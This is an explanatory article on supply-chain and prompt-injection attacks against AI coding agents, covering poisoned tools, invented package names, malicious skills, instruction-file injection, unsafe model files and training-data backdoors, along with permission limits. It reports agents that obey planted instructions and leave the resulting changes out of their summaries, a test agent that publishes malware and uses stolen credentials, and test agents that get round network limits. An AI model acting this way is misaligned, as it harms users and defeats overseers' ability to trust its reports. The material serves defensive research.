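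Security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks of this type on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the French government and others, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*). His examples include the redirect-following flaw in Google's toolbox, which Google fixed by limiting the addresses the toolbox may contact. Another flaw, at the security company Rapid7, was rated only 2.7 out of 10 for severity, so the method's consequences can vary widely. Mohiuddin calls the method "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one system for connecting agents and exploits the trust built into another. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection rather than a new class of attack.

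### Is this only prompt injection under a new name?

Vervier's objection also applies to tool poisoning, which Willison describes as a specialised form of prompt injection. Both are right about the cause, since tool poisoning and other prompt injections exploit a model's inability to reliably separate instructions from data. But a tool description differs from a web page in ways that affect both attack and defence.

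Embrace The Red's *MCP* identifies discovery at run time as the main difference between MCP and earlier ways of connecting tools. A server can supply new tools and descriptions while the agent is in use, so text that the agent's developer never saw can enter the context. The model also must follow much of this text to use the tools properly. A developer can train a model to be suspicious of commands in a web page, but a model that ignored all tool descriptions would be of little use.

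*MCPTox* provides some evidence that attacks through tool descriptions work differently from attacks through fetched content. It put instructions from tests with fetched content into tool descriptions, and almost none worked. A good score against poisoned web pages may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent resists poisoned tools, and vice versa. *Breaking the Protocol* compared attacks on agents that used MCP with attacks on those connected to their tools in other ways. The attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it. The gap was widest for attacks that spread from one server to another, at 61.3% and 19.7%. The models were old, so the rates are out of date, but servers still commonly share a context, which helps one interfere with another.

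Tool descriptions are usually short and seldom need to change, so a person can read them before the first use and the harness can block any later change. This isn't practical for emails and web pages.

Better training against prompt injection would not have prevented the postmark-mcp or Drift thefts, because neither required misleading a model. Preventing such thefts depends on who can publish or alter the code a company runs, and on what its connectors' tokens allow.

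## How do malicious packages get in through an agent?

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews a first upload (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Publishing malware is therefore easy, but the malware does nothing until someone installs it. Agents give attackers new ways to get it installed, because agents choose packages, write install commands and follow setup instructions with little supervision.

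### What an installation can run

In August 2025, attackers added a script to updates of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The script ran automatically during installation. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, it searched each computer for files containing secrets, and the attackers stole thousands of developer credentials. The script also checked whether command-line agents such as Claude or Gemini were installed.

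A package without an install script can still do harm once a program loads it. The launcher npx asks for confirmation before it installs and runs a package, but the prompt gives the user little information. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database library. The command failed because nobody had published the package it named. If a stranger had published it, Eriksen would have seen a name, a version number and a question about whether to proceed, and he admits he would have pressed "y".

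The pause was never a strong defence, but a person who has to type an unfamiliar package name may stop to look it up. An agent can write the command and answer the question itself, so the developer may learn of the package only after its code has run. A warning may not help either. In the study that Zorz reports, an agent read that a package was deprecated and installed it anyway.

### Names that models invent

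Models sometimes recommend plausible packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model programming questions, collect the package names it invents and publish malware under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and found that about 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. They also reran prompts that had produced invented package names, ten times each, and 43% of the names came back every time. Registering an invented name helps an attacker only if models produce it again.

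Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer ones the same questions, collected 199,840 answers and later checked the package names against the live registries. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the smallest share of the packages it mentioned, 3.6%, and GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest, 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with downloadable weights, invented 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group. However, the best new model was no better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best in the earlier study.

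Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, and found that on average they invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half. Adding retrieved text to the context cut the average to 11.5%, while some methods that change how a model picks its next token raised it.

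Both studies tested models that only answered questions. An agent can search the web or query the registry first, which may lower its rate of invented names, but checking that a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small local models already belonged to packages on PyPI, either low-quality ones occupying the name or lookalikes of real ones. Churilov's rates exclude these names because he counted a name as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote it.

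All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to be doing this yet. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of the 25 had carried malware, and researchers may have reserved some of the others to keep attackers out. Churilov's list of the 104 names was accidentally public during those months, and strangers did not register those names more often than the rest. With so few registrations, though, the comparison could have detected only an increase of roughly tenfold or more.

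An invented package name can also spread when people copy instructions that contain it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reports finding react-codeshift, a package nobody had ever published, in the instructions of 237 GitHub repositories. A model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced the name to a single change in October 2025 that added 47 machine-written skills to a public collection. Other people copied the collection, and one translated the instructions into Japanese without noticing that the command could not work.

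Eriksen registered the name himself in January 2026 and published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four a day after that. Unused packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. He concludes that agents following the skills made the later downloads. This is plausible, but people copying the command would produce the same pattern.

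### Outdated documentation

Companies make similar mistakes in their own documentation. Many now publish an llms.txt file, which describes a website or product for AI agents and often includes installation commands. The Israeli start-up Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software that was missing, renamed or otherwise out of date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. Other accounts give slightly different counts. The report quoted by Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, gives a total of 8,265 files, of which 120 (about 1.5%) pointed to packages or web domains that anyone could register.

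Pandex registered a handful of the available names and published harmless packages that contacted its server when they ran. Within an hour, it received a message from the network of a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these records showed that Claude, Codex and a third agent, Hermes, were involved. This is better evidence than Eriksen's download counts.

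In a separate test, Pandex asked agents to build a small project using a vendor's documentation, without mentioning llms.txt. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's Luna and Sol models ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 30% of the time. The article doesn't give the number of runs, so the exact rates mean little, but even 30% is far higher than the rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tool descriptions, where Opus 4.8 followed the attacker in only 8 of 530 runs.

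The difference probably lies in the instruction. A poisoned tool description asks for something odd, such as sending a settings file to a stranger, and a model can learn to refuse that. Here the vendor wrote an ordinary instruction in good faith, and it became dangerous only when somebody else claimed the package name. Because the instruction itself isn't hostile, training a model to recognise hostile text won't help much.

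Attackers had already used this route. Clerk, which provides login systems for other companies' websites, published an llms.txt file containing a command for a package name that didn't exist on npm. Хакер's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) reports that a stranger had registered the name and put malware there before Pandex found the mistake. Clerk corrected the file and said that the command was safe for anyone who had already installed its plugin, which supplied a program with the same name, but that others could have installed the malware.

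An AI agent has also carried out such an attack. During one of Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for developers to install a package that was missing from PyPI. According to Sophos, the model created an email address, opened an account and uploaded a malicious package under the missing package's name to the real PyPI registry. The package was available for about an hour and reached 15 systems outside the test. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to examine them. SC Media, summarising a report by the software-security organisation OWASP, says the agent then used credentials from the scanner to enter the company's systems.

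### Packages written for agents to choose

An attacker can also publish a package that an agent will pick on its merits, rather than wait for the agent to get a package name wrong. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes one such campaign, which Pezo's company, ReversingLabs, named PromptMink and attributes to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

The attackers published two layers of packages. The first layer was bait, and its packages contained working functions for cryptocurrency developers and no malicious code. Each listed many dependencies. Most of these were popular and genuine, but one or a few came from the second layer and stole data. Early versions of the malware copied settings files that might contain keys. Later versions also copied entire projects and gave the attackers remote access to the computer.

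Because of this split, removing the malware did little to disrupt the campaign. On 7 October 2025, npm took down one of the second-layer packages. The attackers published the same code under a new name that day and then updated the bait to use it, so the bait kept any reputation it had built up. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

Pezo suspects the real targets were coding agents, because the attackers published so many packages and gave each one an introduction boasting about how well it did its task. He found two cases that fit. In one, an agent called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for agents, that it needed a function from one of the bait packages to create a cryptocurrency. In the other, someone added the same package to an automated trading program on 28 February 2026, in a change that listed Claude Opus as co-author.

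These cases show that agents were involved, but they don't support ReversingLabs' stronger claim that the packages deceive agents more often than people. The co-author label doesn't show whether the model or the developer chose the package, and a boastful introduction can persuade a human too. Pezo's better argument is that attackers can test an introduction on a model, which they can't do with the developers they hope to deceive. They can give the model the kind of task their victims will have, see which package it recommends, and revise the introduction until it recommends theirs.

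### Code that arrives only at run time

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates an attack in which the harmful code is never in the project, unlike PromptMink's malware, which was in a package that a scanner could open. Hall and Engelbrecht work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI products.

A developer asks Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. The agent reads the instructions and installs what the project needs, but the program stops and displays an error with instructions to run a setup command first. Such errors are common, and the agent runs the command. The setup script then fetches a short text from a place the attacker controls and executes it. In the demonstration, this gave the attacker a live command line under the developer's account, while the developer saw only two ordinary progress messages.

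Hall and Engelbrecht overstate how hard this attack is to detect when they write that no scanner or reviewer would catch it. The project contains a script that executes whatever it downloads, and a careful reviewer would object to that line without knowing what the download contains. Hall and Engelbrecht are right that the download itself can't be reviewed in advance, because the attacker can serve something harmless for months and then replace it in a moment without changing the project. They demonstrated the attack on one product and give no success rate.

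Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats the advice that agents should show the developer everything a command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. This would help with scripts, but a server can send one text when the agent checks and another when the script runs.

### The Cline incident

Agents can also help attackers publish malware under a trusted name. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers can install from npm. Its maintainers used another agent, running on Claude, to answer issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can open on the project's GitHub page. From 21 December 2025, that agent also had permission to run commands of its own choice.

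According to The Hacker News, the security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an instruction in an issue's title could make the agent that answered Cline's issues run an attacker's commands. The job that answered issues shared stored files with the job that built Cline's nightly test release. An attacker could therefore tamper with those files, wait for the nightly build to use them and steal the credentials Cline used to publish nightly releases. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

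On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline. The only change was an install script that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity. Whoever held the token could have published something much worse, but a researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, judged the impact of this release to be low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service.

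Cline's notice confirms the stolen token and the unauthorised release. How the intruder got the token is less certain. The Hacker News says nobody knows who was responsible, but also states that Khan's route is "exactly what happened". Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a Grith blog post which says that an attacker opened an issue on 28 January with an instruction hidden in its title and went on from there to the release. Superagent (2026) treats Khan's discovery and the February release as separate incidents, but adds that someone seems to have tried the route before Khan made it public.

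Khan's route is therefore the most likely explanation, but these accounts don't identify the intruder or establish a motive. The weakness would have been serious even if the token was stolen another way, because a job that reads messages from strangers had a path to the job that publishes software to every user.

Cline then switched to trusted publishing, in which the build service proves its identity to the registry and receives a separate credential for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal.

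### Worms in the registries

Trusted publishing doesn't help if the attacker controls the build that requests the credential. In May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud got into the build process of TanStack, a family of libraries for web applications, and stole publishing credentials from it. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how the worm then spread by itself, using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other packages, whose users could be infected in turn. The worm's code ran when an infected package was installed, even if the developer never used the package.

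The worm infected more than 170 packages. SC Media reports that these had over 518 million downloads, but that figure seems to reflect the packages' general popularity, not the number of infected copies. OpenAI confirmed that the worm compromised two employees' devices and that the attackers stole a limited amount of credential material.

Some of the infected packages were components that companies use to build AI systems. They included version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's Python library for using its models and version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, a library that checks a model's inputs and outputs. LiteLLM and Microsoft's agent toolkit have also had malicious releases. Attackers can therefore compromise an AI system through the software it is built on, regardless of what its model does.

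Later waves got in by other routes. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes one that infected 317 npm packages and searched for cloud keys, database logins and password-manager vaults. A second SafeDep post of the same name reports that on 28 August an attacker published ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool with 671,000 downloads a month. The attacker did this without stealing any npm credentials. Anyone could start the project's release process by leaving a certain comment, and the process then ran the outsider's code with permission to publish. The malicious versions were therefore released under the package's real identity.

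A related worm, Miasma, put hidden malware into 32 of Red Hat's packages for cloud services and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. SC Media says the two worms also exploited coding assistants' configuration files.

All of these worms can spread without an agent, but agents make it easier by running more installations with fewer people watching, often on machines that hold the credentials the worms look for.

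### What registries and installers can block

Registries block some dangerous names. When Churilov sent PyPI an early version of his list, which had more than 100 PyPI names, its security team found that the registry's rules left only 41 open to registration. npm often replaces malware it removes with a placeholder, which stops another attacker from taking the name. Churilov's models still suggested 13 packages that npm had replaced with placeholders.

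Companies can turn off install scripts, install only from a private registry of approved packages, or refuse any release less than, say, a week old.

| Attack | Waiting a week | Private registry of approved packages | Install scripts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's unauthorised release | Blocks it | Blocks it, unless someone approves it within the eight hours | Blocks the extra installation |
| Malware under an invented or outdated name | Delays it by a week | Blocks it, unless someone approves the name | Misses code that runs when the agent starts the package |
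| PromptMink | Misses packages that are more than a week old | Blocks it only if the reviewer examines the dependencies | Misses it, because the code runs when a program loads the package |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Blocks infected releases that someone reports within the week | Blocks releases that nobody has approved yet | Blocks code that runs on installation |
| 0DIN's demonstration | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

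A waiting period works only if somebody finds the malware before the period ends. The finder needn't be a victim, since the first-day downloads of Eriksen's package suggest that scanners fetch new packages almost at once. But some malware lasts much longer, and one campaign that included the malicious npm package function-color went unnoticed for about two years (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, 2026). A team can exempt urgent security fixes from the wait, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as one.

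A private registry is the best of the three at stopping wrong names. If a model invents a package, the installation fails and the agent has to find another way. This protection disappears if the registry fetches any missing package from npm on request, as many company mirrors do to save time. Reviewers also have to examine dependencies, because PromptMink's bait would pass a review of the package alone. The registry also becomes a target: in July 2026, according to SC Media, OpenAI's test agents exploited flaws in the company's internal package store to get around limits on their network access.

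Most packages work with install scripts turned off, but some need a script to compile or download a component. Those installations may fail or leave the package unusable, so someone has to decide which scripts to allow. An agent may treat such a failure like the error in 0DIN's demonstration and turn the scripts back on to finish its task. The setting should therefore be kept where the agent cannot change it.

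## How can instruction files, skills and model weights carry an attack?

Package scanners check for known flaws and suspicious code. But some of the files developers give agents are mostly prose, such as project instructions and skills, or mostly numbers, such as model weights. These files can change what an agent does without containing any code a scanner would flag.

### Instruction files

Many coding agents read standing instructions from a file in the folder they work in, such as AGENTS.md for Codex or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The shop's developers might use this file to explain how to run the tests. The harness presents the file as guidance for the project, so the model has more reason to follow it than a command on a web page.

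NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a malicious package can exploit this trust. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a small library and used it in a program that printed "Hello, World!". They then asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

1. Codex built and ran the program, which also ran the library's code.
2. The library checked for a setting that identifies Codex's environment, found it, and wrote an AGENTS.md file.
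3. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute pause to the program, ignore the user's request, and keep the pause out of every summary.
4. Codex added the pause, along with a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it.
5. The summary that Codex submitted for review left out the pause.

The greeting never changed, so a developer who read the code or ran the program would have noticed a problem. NVIDIA describes one demonstration and gives no success rate.

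OpenAI replied in August 2025 that the attack did not add significantly to the risk from a compromised dependency, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker's code was already running. OpenAI is right about the pause, since the library could have delayed the program without the agent. But the agent put the attacker's change into the project's own code, where it would remain after someone removed the library. That code might also reach customers, even if developers used the library only for testing and never shipped it.

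OpenAI's reply also doesn't cover instruction files that arrive without a malicious package. Backslash Security describes an attack in which someone adds an AGENTS.md file to a shared repository, and a developer then copies the repository and gives Codex a routine task. In the company's tests, the attack collected files containing cloud keys and npm publishing tokens.

### A file in the Downloads folder

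A website can also supply the instruction file. In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file had led a coding agent to try to install the malicious npm package function-color. Nobody knew how the file got there. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that browsers such as Chrome, Edge and Firefox let a page save a file to that folder without a click. Operating systems require approval before running a downloaded program, but they treat AGENTS.md as harmless text.

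Forever tested the file on Codex and wrote a different one for Claude Code. Help Net Security gives three success rates.

| Agent and file | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with the attacker's file | Codex ran the program that the file told it to install | Over 90% |
| Claude Code, with Forever's file | Claude Code saved a setting that sends its requests to Forever's server | About 50% |
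| Claude Code, with Forever's file | Forever ran its own code during the same session | About 20% |

The 90% rate for Codex and the 50% rate for Claude Code aren't directly comparable, because the attacks used different files with different instructions, and Claude Code normally asks the user to approve a settings change of this kind. It's also unclear what the 50% measures, because Clubic and Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) describe it as including the later step in which Claude Code runs remote commands. None of the three accounts gives the number of attempts.

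Both attacks could outlast the session. Codex changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in any folder ran the attacker's command. Claude Code's redirected requests carried the user's login token, which Forever replayed to take over the account. The attack on Codex works only if the user has already marked the Downloads folder as trusted, but about half of Forever's customers at least sometimes run a coding agent in that folder.

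Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. However, the companies could change that design. Codex prompts the user to decide whether to trust a folder, and it could do so again whenever a new instruction file appears there. A harness could also prevent the model from editing the harness's settings. Neither change would require the model to recognise a malicious instruction.

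Forever also advises asking the user to read the file first, which is a weaker protection. In an experiment reported in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), 15 people each checked three README files for anything unusual, and none identified the malicious instructions. Forever's sample, 13 KB of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines, would probably be at least as hard to check.

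### Copied skills that turned malicious

A skill can reach many more people than one project's instruction file, because anyone can publish skills in public collections. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how an attacker used skills.sh, a collection owned by the web-hosting company Vercel, to steal developers' credentials in July 2026.

The attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose project includes a set of skills. On 2 July, the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a similar name and copied the whole project into it. The copied skills were identical to the originals when installs first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, but on 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide to them. The skills kept their listings and existing installs, so someone who reviewed them on 5 July would have approved skills that became dangerous six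 days later.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. One of them referred the agent to the setup guide if Paperclip wasn't running, and other skills referred the agent to that skill. Authors often split a skill across several files so that the agent loads only the text it needs. The guide contained a command that downloaded a program, ran it and deleted it. On a Mac or Linux computer, that program checked 127 locations for cloud keys, publishing tokens and other secrets, then sent what it found to the attacker.

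The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Security researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills were available for 22 days. Vercel and GitHub took them down within 12 hours of a report from Zenity Labs, but people who had installed the skills still had to remove their own copies.

By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the whole family of skills. A person who installed six of the skills counted six times in that total, and repeat installs may have counted again. Automated installs may also have inflated it, since one skill already showed 2,264 installs in the first record of the family, three days after the attacker set up the organisation. Some installs took place before the skills turned malicious. After that, a user lost credentials only if the agent followed the guide or ran the attacker's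 version of Paperclip. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour.

### How well scanners detect malicious skills

A skill scanner has to decide whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. Some scanners use fixed rules, such as flagging commands that read passwords. Others have a language model read the skill, which helps when an attack is written as ordinary advice. Cisco's scanner detected 7.5% of one set of plain-language attacks with rules alone and 96.8% with a model added.

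That result comes from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
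|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, with a model | Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco, with a model | Yang and colleagues | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Cisco, with a model | *MalSkillBench* | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Cisco, with a model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |
| Cisco, rules only | Yang and colleagues | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco, rules only | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| ClawHub's own rules | Yang and colleagues | 7.4% | 0% |
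| Snyk Agent Scan | *MalSkillBench* | 28.7% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The results for Cisco's scanner vary so much partly because the researchers set different thresholds. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked only if the scanner rated a problem high or critical, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted any alert when it tested the rules alone. Results also depend on which skills are tested and which model the scanner uses. For skill-vetter, switching from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised the share of harmless skills flagged from 6.3% to 30.8%.

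The low rate for Snyk is relevant to the Paperclip campaign because skills.sh uses Snyk's scanner and two others. Yang and colleagues left all three out because their code isn't public. Using several scanners together may catch more malicious skills, but it also raises more alarms. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills (31%), but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one.

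Even at the best error rates in the table, most alarms from scanning a public collection would be false, because malicious skills are rare. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. At skill-vetter's error rates, a scan of that collection would catch about 146 of the 157 and flag about 6,200 harmless skills. Only about one flagged skill in 43 would be malicious, and users would probably start to ignore the alarms. The study may have missed some malicious skills, but most flagged skills would still be harmless unless it missed many times more than it found.

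Yang and colleagues also found that the scanners most often raised false alarms because skills accessed credentials or local settings, which many skills need to do. For example, a scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent its API key to the company that had issued the key.

The scanners that used a model missed attacks 1,243 times, and in about three-quarters of these cases the scanner had detected the malicious behaviour but rated it as minor or dismissed it. Better instructions to the model can correct some of these errors. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its overall accuracy score improved in eight of nine settings.

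Scanners can also do well on one collection of skills and badly on another. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple text classifiers on skills from some sources and tested them on skills from others. The strongest classifier caught 95.6% of malicious skills from the unfamiliar sources but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. A scanner's high score on its developer's own test set may therefore not hold for other skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner, SkillFortify, caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. But the harmless skills were synthetic, and the paper acknowledges that real ones would be a harder test because they often run programs and use the network.

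A scan of the Paperclip skills on 5 July would have found nothing wrong. A new scan on 11 July could have found the download command, but legitimate installation guides contain similar commands, and the harmful program was stored elsewhere, as in 0DIN's demonstration.

### Model files that run code

A company that runs an open model on its own computers has to download the model's weights, and some weight files can run code when a program loads them.

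Model files that run malicious code usually do so through pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to Python functions. A normal model file might call a function that arranges numbers into a table. An attacker can replace that call with one that runs a shell command. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model processes any text.

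Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, still accepts pickle files, but since version 2.6 it has allowed only a restricted set of functions by default. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32434, let a specially made file run code anyway.

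A model download can be unsafe even if its weight file is safe, because some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software may run if the user allows it. That code needs the same checks as any other package.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

A file that contains only numbers can still hold a harmful model. The model may have a backdoor, which is behaviour it has learned to show only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and can pass ordinary tests.

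Someone who publishes a modified copy of an open model controls all the training they add. An outsider has to get poisoned documents into another developer's training data, for example by publishing them on the web. Researchers had usually assumed the outsider would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models harder to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against that assumption. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more training text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained each set-up three times.

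Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This behaviour is harmless and easy to measure.

The attack worked on models of all four sizes with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Reaching 0.1%, the share an earlier experiment used, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

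Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, training Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

The experiment leaves open whether 250 web pages could give a commercial agent a dangerous backdoor. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether its backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened with further training on clean text. More complex behaviour, such as stealing an access token during a coding task, might need more poisoned documents. An attacker also can't be sure that a developer will collect the poisoned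 pages and keep them after filtering.

If an attacker did plant such a backdoor in an agent's model, live data could deliver the trigger. The attacker could put an odd phrase in a ticket for the shop's coding agent. Because the phrase wouldn't have to look like an instruction, a filter trained to detect prompt injections might let it through.

Finding a backdoor by trying possible triggers is rarely practical. If the trigger is three words from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years. Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to the trigger usually did not activate the backdoor, so a tester who gets close will usually see no sign of it. They recommend more research on filtering training data and on detecting backdoors in finished models.

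A matching hash confirms that the weights are the ones the developer published, but not that the training data were clean.

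## How should an agent's permissions be limited?

Checks on packages, skills and model weights will miss some attacks, and even a well-trained model will sometimes follow instructions it should have ignored. The damage then depends on what the agent can do, which its operator can control.

The usual rule is least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current task needs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) takes the idea from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, in which every program and user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" and has no access by default. Coding agents, by contrast, usually start with access to the files, logins and network connection of whoever installed them.

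### Why an agent's needs are hard to list

A nightly backup program reads one folder and writes to one server, so its developer can tell from the code what access it needs and grant exactly that. An agent may need access that nobody could have listed in advance. Suppose the online shop's purchasing manager asks an agent to prepare her for Thursday's meeting with a headphone supplier. The agent opens the invitation, finds an email that mentions last year's contract, and then needs the folder that holds the contract.

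Some permissions also depend on circumstances that a simple rule can't capture. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to delete all the temporary files in a project. Whether this is safe depends on how the owner uses those files, which a list of forbidden commands can't take into account.

Granting an agent everything that any task might need is easy, but it leads to what OWASP calls excessive agency, meaning that the agent has more tools, broader permissions or more freedom to act unchecked than its job requires. This risk was sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks for applications built on language models. It is third in the 2026 list, according to Michael Bargury of Zenity, a supporter quoted in the announcement by OWASP (2026). Bargury says that the 2026 edition was the first to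 weigh expert opinion against a large set of real incidents, and that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells security products for agents, so it benefits from that conclusion.

Agents with broad access don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. Writing the limit into the model's instructions doesn't enforce it either. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), three models received the same instruction to require approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. The paper concludes that such an instruction is only a request, and that a single run can't measure how well a model follows it.

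The limit therefore has to be in the harness or in the service the agent calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which an operator can apply the limit. For the meeting agent, the operator could hide every tool except the ones for calendar, mail and documents. It could also allow mail searches only while the agent is gathering material, restrict them to messages that mention the supplier, and remove bank details from the results. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second agent should get only the access it needs for that part.

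### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Limiting each tool's permissions isn't enough if the tools are dangerous in combination, as the mail reader and the web tool were when they leaked a password-reset code. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the three capabilities behind that leak: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out.

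Willison notes that software companies usually fix such leaks by blocking the channel that sends data out, but they can't do this for users who combine tools themselves, which MCP makes easy. A single server can also supply all three capabilities. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues written by strangers, access private repositories and publish proposed code changes.

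Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. "Change state" covers any lasting change, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. The trifecta does not include such changes.

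The meeting agent shows what both rules cost in practice. Suppose it has five tools.

| Tool | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send data out | Lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Yes | Yes, because anyone can send an invitation | No | No |
| Search mail | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fetch a web page | No | Yes | Yes, in the address it requests | No |
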